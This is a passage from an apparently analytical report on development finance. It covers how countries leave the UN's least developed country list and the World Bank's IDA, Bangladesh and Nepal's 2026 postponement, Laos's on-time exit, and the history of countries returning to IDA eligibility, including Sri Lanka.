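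A graduate's new loans can therefore become more expensive at about the same time as it has to repay its old ones faster. The clause gets money to IDA's poorer borrowers sooner, and it is fair that a richer country should give up a subsidy meant for a poor one, but it makes the exit less gradual. IFAD proposed to avoid the overlap by accelerating repayments only after a country had finished moving to ordinary loans. A country that started the move in the 2022–24 funding round would finish in 2027 and could face faster repayment only after that. IFAD also wanted to consult each government at least a year ahead and to exempt loans approved before 2022.

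Lenders also offer voluntary early repayment, which IDA introduced in 2010. The borrower repays everything at once, at a discount that reflects the value of the cheap loan it is giving up. In the example above, it could settle its $60 million debt for about $45 million at the same discount rate. This suits a country with large reserves, and IDA can lend the money again at once.

### Help with adjustment

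Notice periods, extensions and gradual steps give a country time but no money. Direct help with adjustment is scarcer, and much of it is advice. The UN helps governments write their transition strategies and assesses how ready they are. The World Bank's Graduation Task Force is to advise Guyana on its move to blend status and eventually out of IDA. The Bank's programmes in blend countries also address weaknesses that would make market borrowing dangerous, such as low tax revenue in Nigeria and Pakistan.

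In July 2026 Mathiasen and colleagues proposed a more substantial measure, a new kind of IBRD loan at a fixed 3 per cent, with 20 years to repay and a five-year grace period. Its grant element would be about 19 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a blend credit and 6 per cent or less for existing IBRD loans. They suggest using it for social sectors, where spending tends to fall after a country leaves IDA. A government may be less willing to borrow at market rates for clinics than for a power station that will earn money.

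They put the cost to the IBRD at about $1.1 billion a year, most of it for some $8 billion of the new loans. The figure is plausible, since the new loans would have a grant element 13 to 16 percentage points higher than the IBRD's cheapest loans, and 14 per cent of $8 billion is about $1.1 billion. The IBRD would cover this from its profits, which they expect to pass $3 billion a year by 2030.

The main question is whether this is the best use of the money. The IBRD already gives part of its profits to IDA, but the transfers averaged only $311 million a year between 2018 and 2025, or 20 per cent of profits, down from 65 per cent between 2011 and 2017. An extra $1.1 billion would more than quadruple them, and IDA could give all of it as grants to its poorest members. Mathiasen and colleagues would answer that their plan frees far more, because it moves about $10 billion a year of lending to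 better-off countries out of IDA. They are right in the short run, if IDA redirects the money to the poorest. The advantage shrinks later, as the departing countries' repayments run out.

Their plan would also weaken the incentive for blend countries to stay where they are. Governments would be less reluctant to leave if they faced a smaller step than the drop from 30 to 6 per cent. The new loans would need an end date, though, or countries could settle on them as they have on blend status.

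### How well transitions work

The best evidence on withdrawal comes mostly from cases with no transition period, so it is of little use for judging transitions. Borchert and Di Ubaldo chose withdrawals that exporters could not have foreseen, and the Argentine firms had almost no warning either. Measuring the value of notice would require comparing similar products that lost the same preference with and without several years' warning, and none of these studies does that.

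The evidence on IDA is more discouraging. IDA withdraws its support gradually, but other donors still cut their aid soon after a country crossed the cut-off.

The accelerated repayments are slightly reassuring, because IDA had to restore the old schedule for only one of the eighteen countries. But IDA applies the clause only to countries it has judged able to pay, and a country can keep up its repayments while cutting spending on schools or roads.

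Eight countries had left the UN's LDC list by the end of 2024. Botswana left in 1994, before the three-year preparatory period existed, and Equatorial Guinea had oil. Bhutan and São Tomé and Príncipe are still within their EU extensions, and Vanuatu left only in 2020. Cabo Verde, the Maldives and Samoa offer the longest record of results under the present system. The World Bank described their position in 2023 as follows.

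| | Left the LDC list | IDA status | Risk of distress on foreign debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde | 2007 | Blend | Moderate |
| Maldives | 2011 | IDA-only | High |
| Samoa | 2014 | IDA-only | High |

None of the three has returned to the LDC list, but that is an easy test to pass. Cabo Verde's income per person was $4,140 in 2022, almost four times the limit for joining the list.

The worrying debt ratings can't be blamed on graduation. Of the seventeen islands that IDA treats as special cases, fourteen were at high risk of debt distress or already in it. The fourteen included Kiribati and Tuvalu, which were still on the LDC list, and Grenada and Dominica, which have never been on it. Small islands borrow heavily after storms and slumps in tourism whether or not they are LDCs.

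More importantly, all three countries kept support from other schemes after they graduated, so we cannot learn from them how a country copes when all its main benefits end. In 2023 all of them still had IDA's small-economy terms, under the exception for islands, and the Maldives and Samoa could still receive grants. Cabo Verde also remains in the EU's scheme, now under GSP+. The Maldives has fewer trade preferences to fall back on, because as an upper-middle-income country it cannot qualify for standard GSP or GSP+.

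Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of the transition from everything else that happened. The UN chose these countries because they were already doing well, and no similar country left without a transition for comparison. The islands' economies are tiny, and none has an industry that employs as many people as Bangladesh's clothing factories. Their results therefore don't settle whether Bangladesh will struggle, or whether a longer transition would have helped the islands themselves.

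Bangladesh's exit will provide much better evidence, because the tariffs it stands to face are high enough, and its trade large enough, for the effect to show in the data. But if it leaves in November 2026 and keeps its EU access until the end of 2029, the first full year of data after the transition will be 2030.

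## States that asked to leave later

Less than four weeks before Bangladesh and Nepal were due to leave the LDC list in November 2026, the UN General Assembly postponed their exit to 24 November 2029. Both countries met all three of the UN's criteria for leaving when they asked for the delay. Bangladesh will keep its duty-free access to the EU until at least the end of 2032, so there will be no good evidence before 2033 on how a large clothing exporter copes without it.

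### Why a country that qualifies may resist

The criteria measure a country's condition, but what it loses by leaving depends on how much it uses the benefits. Bangladesh's exporters depend so heavily on LDC preferences that the country can pass the tests comfortably and still have a lot to lose. The loss would fall on clothing manufacturers and their workers, who know they would be affected and can lobby. The gains, such as a better reputation with lenders, come slowly and are spread widely.

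A government that asks to leave later can claim that the measure is wrong, that the country has suffered a shock, or that it is not ready. Most governments mix these claims, but each calls for a different remedy.

If the index misses something important about a country, extra time does not help, because the index will still miss it in three years. Tuvalu, Kiribati and Djibouti are close to this position. The UN's Committee for Development Policy (CDP) recommended Tuvalu for exit in 2012, Kiribati in 2018 and Djibouti in 2024, and all three are still on the list of least developed countries (LDCs). According to the CDP's *Enhanced monitoring of countries that are graduating or have graduated* (2025), they pass the income and human assets tests but are among the most vulnerable countries in the world. The CDP accepts that they will need special help for a long time, but wants it to come from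 outside the LDC category, so that leaving the list does not signal that the need has gone.

Letting vulnerability block an exit seems impractical. A country passes the vulnerability test at 32 or below, but developing countries outside the LDC list average 32.2, so a country with their average score would narrowly fail. Solomon Islands scored 50 in 2025, far worse than the LDC average of 39.8, but it has an exit date because it passes on income and human assets.

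A request based on a shock is easier to check. A cyclone or a collapse in the oil price has a date, and its damage shows up in the accounts. The country should also recover, so a postponement of fixed length makes sense.

A state's claim that it is not ready to leave is the hardest to judge, because a government that wasted its preparatory period looks just as unready as one that had bad luck. A later exit date helps only if the government uses the extra time differently.

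### The UN's crisis procedure

The CDP monitors countries from the decision on their exit until some years after they leave. Between 2009 and 2021, only 13 per cent of these countries sent it a national report on their transition, compared with 61 per cent between 2022 and 2025. The CDP has also added a crisis response process, which lets it act at any time of year instead of waiting for its annual session.

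A government normally starts the process with a written request, though the CDP can start it after an extreme climate event or a conflict. The CDP then collects evidence from UNCTAD, the UN's economic department, its regional commissions and its coordinators in the country. It considers whether external shocks have seriously impaired the country's preparations or created a significant risk that it will stop meeting the criteria. Either finding can justify more time. The CDP has no money, so more time is the only help it can directly offer, and it reported little progress in linking the process to other kinds of support.

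The CDP's own review found that up-to-date economic data are scarce in the countries that most need monitoring, and that the process lacks clear guidance on how to respond. It also found that some governments hesitate to declare a crisis because they worry about how it will look abroad. That reluctance probably prevents some frivolous requests, but it may also delay serious ones.

Solomon Islands was the first country to use the process. On 25 August 2023 the Assembly postponed its graduation by three years, to 13 December 2027 (United Nations, *GA resolution on postponement of Solomon Islands graduation from the LDC category*). The CDP had found that shocks had severely disrupted the country's preparations. According to LightCastle Partners, a Dhaka consultancy, the shocks were natural disasters and internal instability (*Bangladesh's LDC Graduation*, 2026).

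Angola is the strongest case for postponing exit after a shock. When falling oil prices cut its revenue, it went directly to the General Assembly and won an extension with Portugal's help, according to Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation deadline may be extended on condition on reforms*. Angola then stopped meeting the graduation criteria altogether and no longer has an exit date. If it had left on schedule, it would have lost its LDC benefits just as it became poor enough to need them again.

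### Bangladesh changes its mind

The UN General Assembly's *Graduation of Bangladesh, the Lao People's Democratic Republic and Nepal* (2021) gave the three countries five years' notice. The Committee for Development Policy (CDP) was to consider at its 2024 review whether five years had been enough and whether to recommend more. It concluded that no further extension was necessary.

For the next year and a half the official view hardly changed, even though a student-led uprising brought down Bangladesh's government in the summer of 2024. In its 2025 report the CDP described Bangladesh as well on track and noted that Nepal met the income criterion for the first time. Its separate monitoring report on Bangladesh (UN Committee for Development Policy, 2025) was more cautious, and recorded that the country had lost momentum because of the upheaval. In November 2025 Bangladesh itself reported that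 it was on course to leave a year later, according to the economist Fahmida Khatun's *Deferring Bangladesh’s LDC graduation and the road ahead*.

A report that reached the head of the interim government early in 2026, however, found substantial gaps in the country's readiness. It said political instability had "delayed or derailed key reform processes", according to The Daily Star's *‘Substantial gaps’ found in LDC readiness*. The interim government never asked for a delay. But Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation* reports that, before leaving office, the government suggested working with Nepal and Laos to seek an extension until 2030 and left the choice to its elected successor.

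The Bangladesh Nationalist Party took office on 17 February 2026 and wrote to the CDP the next day, asking for three more years. Its letter listed nine shocks. According to LightCastle Partners' account of the CDP's assessment, the CDP had already considered four of them when it decided against an extension in 2024, and the other five had appeared or worsened since then. The first four were the aftermath of the pandemic, the effects of Russia's war in Ukraine, tighter global credit and the slow recovery of trade. The other five were conflict in the Middle East, uncertainty over trade rules, irregularities in the banks, the change of government, and a funding crisis for more than a million Rohingya refugees.

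The most serious of these, the war in Iran, broke out on 28 February, ten days after Bangladesh's letter asking for more time. It threatened the gas that Bangladesh imports through the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar alone supplies 78 per cent of the country's liquefied natural gas. The government had decided to seek a delay because of older problems, some of which the CDP had already found to be insufficient grounds, and the war then gave it a much better case.

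### Nepal follows

Nepal wrote to the CDP on 13 May and again on 15 May. According to IANS's *Nepal requests UN to postpone LDC graduation until 2030 citing economic risks*, Nepal gave five reasons: the effect of conflict in West Asia on trade and remittances; the loss of duty-free access, which the government said could eliminate up to 35 per cent of manufacturing jobs; delays in carrying out its transition strategy; an incomplete recovery from the pandemic; and rising food, fuel and fertiliser prices. The World Bank expected Nepal's economy to grow by only 2.3 per cent that year.

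An official in the prime minister's office gave two further motives in The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal will seek delayed LDC graduation citing economic constraints* (2026). The private sector was pressing for a delay, and Bangladesh, which was on the same timetable, had already asked for one. The second motive is understandable for a small exporter whose larger competitor might keep its preferences, but it means one country's request can prompt another even if the second country's circumstances have not changed.

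Nepal qualified for exit without passing the income test. Its income per head was still just below the threshold at the 2024 review, but had risen above it by 2025. Onlinekhabar, a Nepali news site, concluded that a deferral was hard to justify on the statistics, although the economy's structural weaknesses remained.

### What the CDP advised

The CDP's assessment of Bangladesh, published in early June, found that the country faced "a very low risk" of falling below the thresholds in the near to medium term, according to The Financial Express' *Bangladesh's LDC graduation likely to be deferred*. This ruled out one of the two grounds for extra time in the CDP's procedure, but the CDP supported an extension on the other, that shocks had disrupted preparations.

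The CDP did not support as long a deferral as Bangladesh wanted. According to The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026), the CDP noted that three years would match all five earlier extensions, but thought a shorter one would better support a lasting exit. Because Bangladesh meets the graduation criteria so comfortably, it reasoned, a longer deferral would only postpone the benefits of leaving, such as weaning its firms off preferences and moving into more productive work. People involved in the process expected one or two years. Bangladesh's finance ministry announced only that the CDP had taken a positive position, and the Atlantic Council's *Nepal and Bangladesh are delaying LDC graduation. Now comes the hard part* wrongly says the CDP recommended three years for Bangladesh.

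The CDP made Bangladesh's extension conditional on significant progress on domestic reforms (United Nations, *Bangladesh graduation status*) and Nepal's on a clear, time-bound plan for revising its transition strategy (United Nations, *Nepal graduation status*). On 21 July the Economic and Social Council took note of this advice and recommended that the Assembly act before 24 November.

The deadline mattered because a country leaves on the date the Assembly has set unless someone acts. Huda (2026) explained in September, in *BD LDC graduation now faces UNGA test*, that Bangladesh would have left on schedule without a vote, so it had to build support for a delay.

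### The vote of 29 October

Uruguay introduced the resolution for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, and no delegation opposed it. France, Canada and the European Union spoke in favour, but all three pressed Bangladesh to carry out reforms, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029*. The Assembly gave both countries the full three years.

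The resolution asks Bangladesh to advance its reforms, carry out its transition strategy and report its progress to the CDP each year. The CDP's procedure covers external shocks, so an uprising and a change of government should not count as grounds for an extension. According to Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment*, the resolution notes the CDP's view that the framework does not recognise domestic political transitions as a ground, but that the complexity and specific nature of Bangladesh's transition merit consideration. It adds that domestic problems worsen external shocks and limit a government's ability to respond to them.

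The last argument is true, but it would apply to nearly every country that asks for a delay. A weak tax system or an unstable coalition makes any external shock harder to absorb. The CDP can still insist that a request begin with an external shock, but it will find it harder to judge how much of the damage the government caused.

### Laos leaves on time

Laos had received the same five years' notice and did not get a postponement. It left the list on 24 November 2026, the ninth country to do so, according to an UNCTAD announcement reported in The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries*.

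Laos was in some ways in a worse position than Bangladesh. At the 2024 review its average income, $2,503 per person, was lower than Bangladesh's, and it passed the vulnerability test by about two points, compared with ten for Bangladesh. The World Bank put its public and publicly guaranteed debt at 87 per cent of GDP in 2025. Interest took 16 per cent of government spending that year, while health and education together took 10 per cent. If the Lao government had wanted to argue that the country was not ready to graduate, it would have had plenty of evidence.

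The difference seems to be what each country stood to lose. Nearly two-thirds of Laos's goods exports go to its neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the bloc's free-trade partners, where the UN expects them to remain duty-free, according to CafeF's *Lào đạt thành tựu lịch sử sau 55 năm* (2026). Lao clothing makers that sell to the EU face higher tariffs, but clothing does not dominate the economy as it does in Bangladesh. Laos can also seek help without staying on the list. When it left, the Assembly was considering a resolution asking Laos's trading partners to maintain their support until 2031.

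Some losses will come sooner. The UN Development Programme has warned that Japan and South Korea may offer Laos less favourable loans and that Laos could lose access to a fund reserved for LDCs, according to The Thaiger's *Laos becomes first Southeast Asian nation to leave LDC list* (2026).

### Was the delay justified?

The argument against postponement starts with the long notice Bangladesh has had. It first met the graduation criteria in 2018, so by the new date it will have had eight years' notice instead of the standard three. According to Sylhet Mirror's *Govt seeks three-year deferment of LDC graduation*, its letter to the CDP admitted that it had not completed the policy changes it needed. The government blamed repeated crises, but some of the main weaknesses are older. Bangladesh's tax authority has missed its original revenue target for fourteen years in a row, starting years before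 the pandemic.

The latest figures on Bangladesh's tax revenue and bad loans were also worsening when it asked for more time. Tax revenue fell from 7.2 per cent of GDP to less than 7 per cent in the year to June 2025. Bad loans rose from 30.6 per cent of all bank lending in December 2025 to 32.3 per cent three months later, about five times Sri Lanka's rate. A reform plan from 2025 would raise tax revenue to 10.5 per cent of GDP, but only by 2035, well after the new exit date. Neither problem is likely to be fixed in three years.

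Firms also have reason to dislike a moving date. A clothing manufacturer that bought new machines to meet the stricter rules of origin after 2029 has already spent the money, while a competitor that expected the government to win a delay has saved it. Another delay would make waiting look even better. Bangladesh's trade agreement with Japan suggests that a deadline can push governments to secure market access before exit. The two governments signed it in February 2026, when the exit was nine months away, and it gives duty-free access to Japan for about 97 per cent of the products Bangladesh exports.

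The best argument for the delay is that the war in Iran drove up energy and shipping costs just as Bangladesh was due to finish its preparations. Growth had already slowed from 5.8 per cent in the 2023 fiscal year to 3.7 per cent in 2025. Tariffs would rise later, because preferential access to the EU market continues after LDC status ends, but the government would have had to apply for GSP+ and rewrite its laws during an energy crisis.

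The new date also brings Bangladesh's exit close to Cambodia's, a competing clothing exporter due to leave on 19 December 2029. Under the old timetable, Bangladesh would have faced EU tariffs three years before Cambodia. The delay does not address competition from Viet Nam and India, which have their own trade agreements with the EU.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly that the thresholds measure a country's past, not the present resilience that graduation tests. It notes that Bangladesh and Nepal score only about 40 on UNCTAD's index of productive capacity, compared with 47 for the average developing economy. It also says that the eight earlier graduates left in a relatively benign world economy, which is hard to reconcile with Vanuatu's graduation in December 2020, during the pandemic.

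The size of Bangladesh's claimed loss deserves some doubt. Bangladesh told the UN that it could lose $17.5 billion of exports a year, nearly three times the loss that Bekkers and Cariola forecast for twelve departing countries together. Governments asking for more time have an incentive to choose the highest estimate.

On this evidence, the CDP's position was about right, and the third year had more to do with precedent than with need. A year or two would have covered the energy shock and the first phase of the new government's reforms. Nepal's own officials had thought that at least two to two and a half years were necessary.

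### Which grounds have worked

| Country | Main ground | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Angola | Fall in oil prices | Extension; later stopped meeting the criteria |
| Bangladesh, Laos, Nepal (2021) | Pandemic | Five years' notice instead of three |
| Solomon Islands (2023) | Disasters and instability | Three more years |
| Bangladesh (2026) | Conflict, energy and trade disruption, political transition | Three more years |
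| Nepal (2026) | Conflict abroad, delayed preparation | Three more years |
| Tuvalu, Kiribati, Djibouti | Extreme vulnerability | Exit deferred since the CDP's recommendation |

Requests based on external shocks have the best record, as the procedure intends. Lack of readiness has never been enough on its own, but a country can cite it alongside a shock, as Bangladesh and Nepal did, and most countries can find a shock in any five-year period. The procedure does not accept the claim that the measure is wrong as a ground for delay, yet that claim has led to the longest delay. Tuvalu is still on the list fourteen years after the CDP recommended its exit, longer than any formal extension has lasted.

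The length of an extension does not depend on the size of the shock. Solomon Islands and Bangladesh have very different economies and problems, but both got three-year extensions. A customary length avoids argument and matches the UN's three-year review cycle, but it also gives governments no reason to show how long they need to fix their problems.

Longer notice is also becoming normal. The Assembly described the five years it granted in 2021 as exceptional. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2024) then found in its review that Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal all needed five years. More recently, ministers and officials accepted that five years should be the minimum and that another three could be necessary after a shock, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. A country that received both would have eight years, as Bangladesh and Nepal now do.

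### Can the UN enforce 2029?

The CDP has announced that it will not support another extension for Bangladesh. LightCastle Partners is too confident in concluding that 2029 is therefore a hard deadline because the country will have used up the goodwill of the institutions involved. The CDP only advises, and a country can take its case to the General Assembly without the CDP's support, as Angola's route shows. The CDP also found no need for an extension in 2024 but supported one two years later.

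The reform conditions are weaker still. As LightCastle Partners points out, Bangladesh faces no penalty for ignoring them, because exit depends only on income, human assets and vulnerability. Bangladesh will leave in 2029 whether or not it reforms its banks, unless it persuades the Assembly that it is still not ready. Unreformed banks would be its best evidence for that, so the condition gives a government that wants to stay no reason to comply.

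After a disaster in Nepal, a research group called Change Initiative proposed an alternative, "graduation-with-conditions", according to The Himalayan Times. A country would leave the list on schedule but keep its cheap finance until it had met agreed targets for reconstruction and resilience. Help would be tied to a need that officials can check, and the exit date would not move. The proposal also has an incentive problem, because a country that missed its targets would keep the money for longer. Each donor would also have to agree.

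### Who pays for the delay

The main cost of a postponement falls on the governments that charge LDCs no tariffs, and the UN pays nothing. Ajker Patrika gives an average tariff of 12.5 per cent for Bangladesh's exports. If that rate applied to all €19 billion of the country's yearly sales to the EU under the scheme, the EU would be giving up about €2.4 billion a year, or €7.1 billion over three years. The true figure is smaller, because some goods would qualify for reduced rates and Bangladesh would sell less if its goods faced tariffs. European shoppers and Bangladeshi factories share the benefit of the exemption.

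The EU knew this and still supported the delay. It may have thought stability in a country with a new government was worth the money, or it may not have wanted to be the only opponent. Assembly members that pay nothing for these preferences had as much say as those that pay for them.

Poorer LDCs lose little when another country keeps its tariff preferences, which may help explain why UN postponements of graduation attract so little opposition. A late exit from IDA, by contrast, uses up money that those LDCs could have had.

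Extensions can disadvantage competitors that graduated on time. Lao clothing makers can count on duty-free access to the EU only until the end of 2029, while Bangladeshi factories will keep theirs for at least three years longer, even though Bangladesh scored better than Laos on all three criteria at the 2024 review. Solomon Islands is due to graduate next, in December 2027, and its government can now compare what Laos gained by leaving on schedule with what Bangladesh gained by asking for more time.

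## Countries that returned to eligibility

A country that graduates and then falls into a crisis may need its old status back. Whether it can return, and how quickly, affects how much it risks by leaving. IDA has the longest record of readmitting countries. The World Bank uses the term "reverse graduation" for cases where a country graduated from IDA after the IBRD judged it creditworthy, then lost some or all of that creditworthiness and qualified for IDA again.

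### Reclassification and emergency access

Reverse graduation is different from reclassification, in which a country that joined the World Bank as an IBRD borrower gains access to IDA. By late 2023 the Bank had reclassified only four countries. Uzbekistan moved in FY02 because its original classification had been temporary. The other three moved under the exception for small islands, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia in 2011 and Fiji in 2019. The Marshall Islands and Micronesia had never borrowed from the IBRD, which did not consider them creditworthy.

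Emergency access leaves a country's category unchanged. IDA's donors agree case by case to give a middle-income country temporary IDA funding because of a particular shock. Of the six countries that received emergency access in the twenty years to 2023, only Jordan, Moldova and Mongolia had already graduated from IDA. Moldova received it twice, for the pandemic and then for refugees from Ukraine. Donors have since pledged separate money for such cases. By December 2023 a crisis facility had about $1 billion for Ukraine and Moldova, according to the World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review and Launch of the IDA21 Replenishment Meetings* (2023).

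Eswatini does not fit any of these descriptions well, because it appears to have returned through an exception for small states and not because of a crisis. The World Bank's *IDA Graduates*, a list of former borrowers, shows that Eswatini received its last credit in FY75 and then graduated. When IDA opened its islands exception to small mainland states, the World Bank's *IDA21 Replenishment* (2024) projected that Belize, Eswatini and Suriname would enter, raising the number of eligible countries from 75 to 78. The number was 78 by FY26, so all three have presumably joined.

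### Thirteen returns

The World Bank counted 46 graduates up to 2023, of which thirteen (28 per cent) had returned to eligibility. Nine of them returned between FY89 and FY94, followed by Indonesia in FY99, Papua New Guinea in FY03, Syria in FY17 and Sri Lanka in FY23. If Eswatini counts, the number that have returned is now fourteen, or 30 per cent.

The table gives ten of the thirteen cases.

| Country | Last credit before leaving | Return | Main cause | Income and cut-off on return | Category on return | Position in FY24 |
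|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | FY65 | FY89 | Lower oil prices | $370; $580 | Blend | Blend |
| Egypt | FY81 | FY91 | Gulf crisis, oil prices, domestic policies | $630; $700 | Blend | Graduated again in FY99 |
| Philippines | FY79 | FY91 | Devaluation, Gulf crisis | $645; $700 | Blend | Graduated again in FY93 |
| Honduras | FY80 | FY91 | Devaluation | $483; $700 | IDA-only | Gap |
| Côte d'Ivoire | FY73 | FY92 | Recession | $730; $740 | Blend | Gap |
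| Cameroon | FY81 | FY94 | Recession, devaluation | $780; $835 | IDA-only | Blend |
| Indonesia | FY80 | FY99 | Asian financial crisis | $770; $925 | Blend | Graduated again in FY08 |
| Papua New Guinea | FY83 | FY03 | Trade shock, drought | $760; $885 | Blend | Blend |
| Syria | FY74 | FY17 | Civil war | $1,153; $1,185 | IDA-only, inactive | IDA-only, inactive |
| Sri Lanka | FY17 | FY23 | Economic collapse and default | $3,820; $1,255 | Gap | Gap |

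Every country that returned to IDA before Sri Lanka met both of the ordinary tests for eligibility. Each had lost creditworthiness and had an income below the cut-off, though Côte d'Ivoire's was below it by only $10.

For many of these countries, the crisis was more than a temporary cash shortage. Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Honduras and Nicaragua later had much of their debt cancelled under the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Initiative, a joint relief scheme of the IMF and the World Bank. Eligibility did not always bring new loans. Syria and Zimbabwe both had long-standing arrears to the World Bank and no active lending programme in 2023.

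Only three of the thirteen have graduated a second time. The Philippines did so in under three years, Egypt in eight and Indonesia in nearly ten. All three had returned as blend countries, so the IBRD still considered them somewhat creditworthy. None of the five that returned as IDA-only had graduated again by 2023. This pattern would make sense if a country's category on return reflects how badly its finances are damaged, but with so few cases it could be partly luck.

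### Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka went from IDA-only to blend status in FY12 and graduated in FY17. It spent five years as a blend country, slightly fewer than earlier graduates typically had. In 2019 the World Bank moved it into the upper-middle-income class, but it dropped back a year later.

By then Sri Lanka's economy was already in difficulty. Growth had slowed in 2019, the year of the Easter Sunday bombings. The pandemic then cut tourism and the money that Sri Lankans abroad sent home, two of the country's main sources of foreign currency. The government ran short of reserves to pay for essential imports and service its foreign debt. In 2022 it defaulted on its international bonds and asked its other creditors to restructure what it owed them.

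After its default, Sri Lanka could not get new loans from either of the World Bank's lenders. The IBRD could not lend to a country that was no longer creditworthy, and Sri Lanka's income was too high to pass IDA's income test. In October 2022 the cabinet decided to seek readmission to IDA. *CB confirms SL looking to lower lending category* (Ahlam 2022) reports that the central bank stressed that the government was not asking for a lower income class. A country's income class depends on its income figures, but the Bank can revise its judgment of a country's creditworthiness.

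IDA's donor and borrower representatives endorsed the return on 2 November, and the World Bank (2022) approved it on 5 December, about eight weeks after the cabinet's decision. IDA had no written criteria for such a case at the time, so the quick approval depended on discretion.

World Bank documents describe Sri Lanka's new status as both "IDA-only" and "gap". The first label fits in that IDA was the only part of the Bank that would make it new loans, though its existing IBRD loans continued. The second describes its loan terms better, because its income was far above the cut-off. In June 2023 its active World Bank projects included $1.09 billion from IBRD and $1.17 billion from IDA, according to the IFC, the Bank's private-investment arm.

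Sri Lanka's income of $3,820 a head was about three times the cut-off of $1,255. The income figure was for 2021, before the default, but a current one would not have helped much, because income would have had to fall by two-thirds to reach the cut-off. No former graduate had previously returned with an income above the cut-off.

The Bank therefore compared Sri Lanka with current IDA countries instead. It projected that Sri Lanka's income would fall below its level at graduation, to roughly the 75th percentile of IDA countries. By that measure, Sri Lanka was about as well off as many countries IDA was still lending to, and refusing it because it had graduated on time would have been odd.

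The Sri Lanka President's Office described reverse graduation as a policy "for a limited period of time", but nine of the twelve countries that returned earlier were still in IDA in 2023. Sri Lanka's income has recovered faster than most of theirs. The country regained upper-middle-income status in July 2026, helped by tourism, remittances and debt restructuring, according to Outlook Business' *Sri Lanka Upgraded to Upper Middle Income Economy by World Bank*. To leave IDA, it still has to convince the IBRD that it is creditworthy.

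### The 2023 framework

After Sri Lanka's return, IDA's representatives asked the Bank's management for a framework to guide later decisions. Management's November 2023 proposal applies to all IBRD borrowers, including countries that have never used IDA.

Creditworthiness remains the main test. The IBRD must find that a country is no longer creditworthy, or has only limited creditworthiness, and that it cannot meet its needs from market lenders or the IBRD itself.

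The framework replaces the cut-off in the income test with the average income of gap and blend countries, excluding small states ($2,226 in FY24). The cut-off had fallen far behind world income, and countries were graduating with incomes well above it, so a graduate could lose a large part of its income and still be too rich to return.

Sri Lanka would not have met the new standard either, because its income of $3,820 was more than 70 per cent above the FY24 average. The framework can accommodate such a case only because the average is a guide, and officials also compare a country's income with its level at graduation and its expected path. They look at poverty and social conditions, exposure to shocks, the quality of public institutions and the government's commitment to reform. Meeting the tests leads to a full review of the country's economy and its ability to sustain a long-term development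 programme, but does not guarantee readmission.

The average also depends on which countries are still in IDA. The Bank's figures imply that it covers about twenty countries, so it would drop by nearly $200 if one with an income of $6,000 a head graduated. If IDA moved its better-off borrowers out sooner, as Mathiasen and colleagues advise, it would also make it harder for them to return. Using a fixed share of world income instead would avoid this problem.

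The framework is meant for deep and lasting crises. For a shock that should pass quickly, the Bank recommends one-off emergency access, which also gives it time to judge whether the country needs longer access. IDA's representatives agreed to adopt the framework at their December 2023 meeting in Zanzibar, as the Bank's May 2024 note confirms, and several pressed for more ways to give countries temporary access after a shock. The three small states account for the whole rise in eligible countries from 75 to 78, so there is no sign that a larger country had used the framework by FY26.

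### What a 28 per cent reversal rate shows

The rate combines groups of countries with very different records, as the Bank's list shows when sorted by the year of each country's last credit before it first left IDA. The rate alone therefore doesn't show that IDA graduated more than a quarter of its former borrowers too early.

| Last credit | Countries | Returned by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| FY61–FY78 | 17 | 3 |
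| FY79–FY83 | 11 | 9 |
| FY93–FY20 | 18 | 1 |

Of the eleven countries that left between FY79 and FY83, all but Thailand and Tunisia came back. Many of the eleven exported oil or other commodities, and oil was at or near its peak price when they left, so their incomes and export earnings probably looked more secure than they were.

IDA most likely graduated countries that had little margin for error, and did so at the top of a boom. That is a form of premature exit, even though the shocks of the following decade were severe and nobody making a credit assessment in 1980 could have predicted the Gulf crisis. If unforeseeable shocks were the whole explanation, countries that had left earlier should have returned at a similar rate, but only three of seventeen did. That earlier group included stronger economies, such as South Korea and Chile, which had more room to absorb a bad decade.

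Sri Lanka's case is more mixed. The IMF (2023) approved a loan of about $3 billion to the country in March 2023 and attributed the crisis to "past policy missteps and economic shocks". No assessor in FY17 could have foreseen the pandemic or the decisions of later governments, though Sri Lanka's dependence on tourism and remittances was already clear. A few more years of IDA credits would have made its debt somewhat cheaper but would not have replaced the lost foreign currency. I don't think the default alone proves that it graduated too soon.

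The rarity of returns since the 1990s is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the median gap between a returning country's last credit and its return is twelve years. Of the eighteen later graduates, eight had been out for at least that long by 2024, and none of them had returned. But only six of the 28 earlier graduates returned within twelve years. At that rate, we would expect one or two returns among the eight, so the absence of any could easily be chance.

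IDA has become more cautious about graduating countries. After the reversals of the 1990s, the World Bank began weighing more factors in graduation decisions, according to its paper *Moving Up the Ladder*. Keeping countries in IDA longer in recent decades has probably prevented some returns, because several of the countries most likely to relapse, such as Cameroon and the Republic of Congo, have never left a second time.

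Two other things kept the number down. Before Sri Lanka's case, a graduate that defaulted while its income was above the cut-off did not qualify, so the count leaves out countries in serious trouble whose incomes were too high. Emergency access also met some of the need. If Moldova and Mongolia are counted along with Sri Lanka, three of the eighteen later graduates have needed IDA's money again (17 per cent instead of 6).

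A low reversal rate is therefore not a good target in itself. IDA could reduce it to zero by never graduating any country, but that would leave less money for its poorest borrowers. A mistaken exit does less harm if the country can return quickly. But readmission comes after the damage, as in Sri Lanka, which had already defaulted when it regained access to cheap loans.

### Returning to the UN list and the tariff schemes

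No country has yet returned to the UN's LDC list. A former member would have to meet the thresholds for joining, which are stricter than those for leaving. Laos, for instance, would have to lose more than half of its income per head to reach the joining threshold of $1,088, and its health, education and vulnerability scores would have to worsen too.

A country is therefore much safer if its crisis comes before its exit date than after. Angola stayed on the list when it stopped meeting the criteria for leaving, but the same setback might not have been enough to bring it back if it had already left. A government that fears a crisis has good reason to ask for its exit to be postponed.

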